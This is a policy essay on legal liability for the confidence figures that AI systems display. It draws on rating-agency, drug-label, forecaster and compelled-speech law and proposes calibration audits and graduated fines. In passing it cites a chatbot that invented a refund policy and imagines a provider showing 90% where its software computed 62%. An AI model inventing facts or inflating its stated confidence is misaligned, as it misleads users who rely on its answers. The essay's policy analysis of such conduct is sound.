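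An AI provider would find the opinion defence harder to use than a rating agency does. The provider built the system, knows more about its errors than any customer, and usually gives each answer to one person. The Californian judges cited a 1985 case in which the US Supreme Court gave less protection to a credit report because it had gone to only five subscribers.

Australian law has been tougher on rating agencies. In 2012 a federal judge there held S&P liable for an AAA rating that no "reasonably competent" agency could have given, as Fideres' *Have Rating Agencies Got Off Lightly in the U.S.?* recounts. Liability under that test depends on the work behind the rating, so a careful agency would not be liable just because a security defaulted.

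### How agencies avoided expert liability

A company that sells securities to the American public must file a registration statement. Accountants and other experts who consent to being named in it are liable for material errors in their part, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably. SEC Rule 436(g) exempted registered rating agencies from this liability until Congress repealed the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, effective 22 July 2010.

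The agencies refused consent. This blocked public sales of asset-backed securities, which are claims on pools of debts such as car loans, because another SEC rule required issuers to disclose any rating that a sale depended on, and they couldn't do so without the agency's consent. Ford's finance company reportedly had to pull a $1.08 billion sale after four agencies withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* (2010).

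SEC staff backed down on the day the repeal took effect. They told Ford that for six months they would not recommend action against issuers of asset-backed securities who left ratings out. Cross called this a transition period in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010). Ford then enlarged the deal to $1.387 billion and sold it (Asset Securitization Report, *Ford Prices ABS Amid Uncertainty*, 2010). In November the agencies were still refusing, and the staff extended the relief "pending further notice" (SEC, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC*, 2010). It was still in place in January 2013 (Chapman, *Repeal of Rule 436(g)*, 2013).

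The industry's trade body said that the whole public securitisation market would have closed without the SEC's no-action letter (Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* (2010)). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the SEC was undoing a reform Congress had intended. Both were probably right, because Congress had imposed a liability that rating agencies could avoid by withholding consent, and the market could not operate without the agencies.

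A law on AI should therefore make the confidence statement a condition of selling a system for the tasks the law covers, so that a provider can't omit the statement and keep its customers. The penalty must also be one the regulator is willing to enforce, because if it is so large that every provider threatens to leave the market, the regulator may back down, as the SEC did.

### What greater liability did to ratings

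Other parts of Dodd-Frank stayed in force. Investors could now sue an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of a security, and agencies lost a legal protection for forward-looking statements. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act, using data from 2006 to 2012. They found no sign that ratings had become more accurate. Other things being equal, the odds of a rating below investment grade rose by 19%. Bond prices also reacted less to downgrades, falling by 0.65% on average, compared with 1.02% before the act.

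Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that agencies had lowered their grades to protect themselves, because nobody sues over a rating that is too pessimistic. They also report that the odds of a "false warning" rose by 84%, but that measure is questionable because it counts every low-rated bond that does not default within a year, and most don't default that soon even when the rating is right. The weaker price reactions are better evidence that downgrades had become less informative. The researchers could only partly adjust for the recession and recovery during the period.

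### The S&P and Moody's settlements

The largest penalties for crisis-era ratings came years later. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay nearly $864 million to the federal government, 21 states and the District.

The agencies' admissions concern broken promises more than wrong predictions. S&P had promised that business relationships would not affect its ratings, yet according to the Justice Department, its executives acknowledged weighing those relationships when they decided whether to update a model. Moody's had published the expected loss that each grade should represent. When that case settled, the department announced that from 2004 Moody's had used a more lenient standard for some Aaa securities without telling the general market, although many issuers knew.

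Investigators could compare Moody's conduct with the numbers it had published, which they could not have done with a bare letter grade. But both cases ended in settlements, so neither produced a court ruling on whether an agency is liable for miscalibration. Moody's (2017) stressed that its agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law, and S&P said the same about its settlement, according to The Washington Times (2015).

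### Drug labels and the missing warning

American patients can sue a manufacturer for failing to warn them, even if the FDA approved the label. In April 2000 a physician assistant injected Diana Levine, a professional musician, with the nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned of gangrene and amputation, but it did not specifically warn against injecting the drug straight into a vein instead of using a drip. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the court reduced to reflect an earlier settlement with the clinic.

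In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug manufacturer argued that federal approval of its label ruled out a patient's state-law claim. Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before seeking approval, so the company could have obeyed both state and federal law. The majority added that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times.

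Makers of generic drugs got the opposite result two years later. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court barred claims against them, by five votes to four, because they must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it on their own. Two patients who suffer the same harm from the same drug may have different rights, depending on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name or generic version. AI raises a similar problem when a deployer can't change the confidence figure that a provider's system displays. The law should ensure that either the provider or the deployer can change the figure, and should place the duty on whichever company can.

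Brand-name manufacturers can escape a claim if the FDA would have refused the warning, but this is hard to prove. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then refused to approve it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). Merck had proposed a warning about thigh fractures for its bone drug Fosamax, and the FDA had rejected it. An appeals court still let the patients sue, because the FDA might have objected only to Merck's wording. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in June 2025, which left Merck facing 1,046 cases (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025)).

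These rulings give manufacturers a reason to propose every warning that a patient might later say was missing. If the FDA accepts a warning, the label gets longer, and if it clearly refuses, the manufacturer gains a defence. An AI provider that faced lawsuits only over overconfidence could protect itself even more easily, by lowering its stated confidence without asking anyone.

### Forecasters who can't be sued

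The US government lets people sue it for many kinds of negligence, but not for misrepresentation or for decisions that involve policy judgment. Courts have applied these exceptions to weather forecasts. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), an appeals court ruled against the families of fishermen who died in a storm, although the forecasters had lacked data from a broken buoy.

Immunity lets a forecaster say 50% without worrying about a lawsuit, and the National Weather Service's rain forecasts are fairly well calibrated even with that protection. But the Service sells nothing and checks its own record. If a company profits from sounding sure, immunity would remove one of the few penalties for exaggerating.

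Italy provides the best-known example of the opposite approach. In early 2009, months of small tremors worried people in the city of L'Aquila. Six scientists and a civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, met there on 31 March to assess the danger. De Bernardinis wrongly told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance.

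In 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. The prosecutors replied that they had charged the men with false reassurance, not failure to predict. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The final rulings thus punished a comforting claim that the science of the time could not support, but not the scientists' assessment, which it could.

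### One wrong answer or a bad record

Suppose seismologists correctly give a 1% chance of a strong earthquake after each of 500 series of tremors. About five strong earthquakes will follow. A country that prosecuted forecasters after every earthquake they had called unlikely would punish these honest experts about five times, and they could avoid it only by raising the alarm all 500 times.

The same problem arises with AI. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and each wrong one costs a user $500. The table shows what the provider would pay under three rules:

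| Stated confidence | Pays for every wrong answer | Pays for wrong answers stated at 80% or more | Pays for a gap in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | $50,000 | Nothing | Fine for an 11-point gap |
| 90% | $50,000 | $50,000 | Nothing |
| 99% | $50,000 | $50,000 | Fine for a 9-point gap |

If the provider must pay for every wrong answer, it has a reason to make fewer mistakes but no reason to state an honest figure, because it pays the same whatever figure it states. Under the 80% rule, the provider does best by stating 79%. Only the fine for a gap in the record gives it a reason to state the true figure.

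A fine based on the record doesn't compensate anyone who relied on a wrong answer, so it can't replace ordinary claims for damages. A law could keep those claims and state that one wrong answer doesn't prove the confidence figure was false.

A single answer can still sometimes prove dishonesty. If the provider's software calculated 62% confidence but the screen showed 90%, a court doesn't need statistics on other answers. One wrong answer also disproves a stated confidence of 100%.

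### When the government can compel a disclosure

American providers may challenge a confidence requirement as compelled speech, since the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak. Courts are more lenient with some required commercial disclosures. The leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state could require him to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and was not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

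Later cases narrowed this exception:

- In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a Californian law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice was not about the centres' own services, and the subject was controversial. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.
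- In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classed it as a probable cause of cancer, but most regulators disagreed.
- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that the reports would force companies to express views on contested political subjects and were not commercial speech.

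The next important ruling may come in a case brought by xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI challenged the law under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In March a federal judge refused to suspend it, partly because consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality (Pao, Brien and Quinn, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, 2026). The judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026).

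xAI's brief to the Ninth Circuit called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied in July that the law regulates "classic commercial speech" (MLex, 2026, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*). The appeal was still pending later that month, when outside groups filed briefs. A victory for California would help a confidence law but would not settle the matter, because a confidence figure is partly a prediction, while a summary of training data describes the past.

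### Is a confidence figure factual and uncontroversial?

Whether a confidence label states a fact or an opinion depends on its wording. "I am 80% sure this is right" expresses a belief, so a provider could argue that the government was forcing it to express an opinion. "In the last audit, 803 of 1,000 answers marked this way were right" reports a count. The recommended label, "about 8 in 10 answers like this one are right", falls between the two. It requires a judgment about which answers are alike, but the provider makes that judgment and an auditor can test it.

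The subject of the question matters too. Few people would find it controversial to count how often an assistant identifies a drug interaction correctly. An official definition of a "right" answer about immigration policy would make the law much more like the one in *X Corp.* Legislators should therefore limit the duty to questions that a checkable event can settle, and let providers state their own measured figure. A compulsory sentence such as "AI answers are unreliable" could fail for the same reason as the glyphosate warning, because some systems are very reliable at some tasks.

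A provider might also argue that the figure is not commercial speech, because it accompanies the product's answers and doesn't advertise anything. California would presumably reply that the figure describes what the customer is paying for, as the rate of side effects on a drug label does. No court has decided this point.

The rating agencies' history suggests that a duty to state confidence will be easier to defend in court and to enforce if the required figure is a report of the system's track record rather than an opinion. The state can more easily defend such a report as a factual disclosure, and a regulator can show when it is false.

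### Software under the EU's new liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

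The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a client who lost money because of bad AI legal advice would have to sue under another law. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

It is also unclear how far the directive covers wrong answers that lead to injury. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper article that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such, but when a chatbot calculates a wrong dose, the software has performed a task incorrectly, which seems more like a product defect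 than a misprint.

Its rules on evidence matter most for confidence figures. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Such rules could include accuracy duties under the AI Act.

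A provider that recorded 62% internally and displayed 90% would therefore have to hand over the record or face the presumption. But a manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has, so a provider could benefit from keeping none. This is another reason for a law to require logs as well as figures.

### Would "80%" protect a provider or incriminate it?

A stated confidence level can help a provider if a user claims to have relied on a wrong answer. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. The chatbot expressed no doubt, but its reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. The airline argued that the passenger could have found the real policy there, and the tribunal rejected the argument. A displayed confidence of 80% would have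 strengthened the argument by giving the passenger a reason to check. The argument might still have failed, because a customer can reasonably expect an airline to know its own refund policy.

The same figure can hurt a provider accused of carelessness. Some American judges compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size, a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose a human check costs $5 and the system states 80% confidence, which implies a 20% chance of error. If a mistake would cost $20, the expected loss is $4 and skipping the check is reasonable. If a mistake would cost $1,000, the expected loss is $200, so skipping the check is unreasonable, and the provider's own figure proves that it knew the risk. Phenergan's label also failed to protect its manufacturer from liability, although it described the injury that Levine suffered.

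A provider that displays no figure is not much safer, because it probably has internal tests showing the same error rate, and a claimant's lawyers can ask for them. Displaying the figure makes the provider's knowledge of the error rate easier to prove but doesn't create it.

The provider's greatest danger is a figure that the record contradicts. Suppose a claimant's lawyers obtain a random sample of 300 answers marked "80%" and find that only 186, or 62%, were right. If answers marked "80%" really were right 80% of the time, a result that bad would occur less than once in a million samples. Pao and colleagues describe a comparable case in which investors sued General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise over claims about driverless cars. The judge dismissed complaints about the phrase "fully driverless", because reasonable investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in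 the car. The judge allowed complaints about "Level 4" autonomy to proceed, because that term has a technical definition.

Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements because people are less likely to measure it against a standard. Providers will probably hear similar advice about confidence figures. Voluntary disclosure would then penalise the most precise companies, which is another reason to make the figures compulsory for all competitors at once.

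### Penalties that grow with the gap

The mildest useful penalty is compulsory relabelling. A provider whose "95%" answers are right 82% of the time would have to display 82% until a later audit supported a higher figure. This requires little of the regulator, helps users immediately, and shows customers that the provider had exaggerated.

For larger or repeated gaps, a fine could rise with the square of the difference between stated confidence and accuracy, multiplied by the number of answers. Small errors would then cost little and large ones a great deal, whichever direction they were in. Here are the fines for ten million answers marked "90%", at a rate of $40 per answer:

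| Share of answers right | Gap | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 points | $160,000 |
| 85% | 5 points | $1 million |
| 80% | 10 points | $4 million |
| 70% | 20 points | $16 million |

If the auditor grades only 250 answers, chance alone would cost an honest provider about $144,000 on average. The regulator could subtract that amount from every result and let providers carry credits forward, so honest providers would pay nothing in the long run. This is gentler than a fixed limit like the one banks face, where one more breach can suddenly raise the cost.

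The rate has to be high enough that the fine exceeds the gain from exaggerating. In the earlier example, inflated figures let a customer skip $1 million of checks on 200,000 documents. If confidence in those documents was ten points too high, a rate of $40 would produce a fine of only $80,000. The rate would need to be above $500 for the fine to exceed the $1 million.

Suspension, the last resort, should apply only to the task where the system failed. Dodd-Frank lets the SEC suspend a rating agency's registration for one class of securities if its ratings of that class are inaccurate. A regulator could likewise stop a provider from selling a system for drug dosing while still letting the provider sell it for answering tax questions.

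### Protecting honest low confidence

If every "60%" can be used against them in court, providers may refuse to answer hard questions or omit the figure wherever the law allows. A safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet set conditions, could prevent this. It could provide that a low figure, or a decision to lower one after an audit, is not by itself evidence that the system was defective or the provider careless. In American courts, a similar rule already generally stops claimants from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because companies would otherwise hesitate to make it.

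The protection needs conditions, or providers would claim it by marking everything "50%":

- The provider's figures have passed an independent audit in both directions, and they score better than a simple table of past accuracy by type of question.
- The user saw the figure that the system calculated, and the log confirms it.
- The audit covered this version of the system and this kind of question.

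The protection also shouldn't cover a system that answers questions it should decline, such as what dose of a drug to give a child when the system is only 60% confident. Stating the low confidence is honest, but answering may still be careless.

European legislators have less freedom to offer such protection. The Product Liability Directive bars contracts and national laws from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so a national safe harbour could reduce regulatory fines or claims for financial loss but not claims for injury. In the United States, Congress could protect providers nationwide by overriding claims under state law. But too broad an override can leave injured people without a claim, as *PLIVA v. Mensing* did for patients who took generic drugs with inadequate warnings. A narrower federal rule could limit how courts use the confidence figure as evidence and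 leave the injured person's claim intact.
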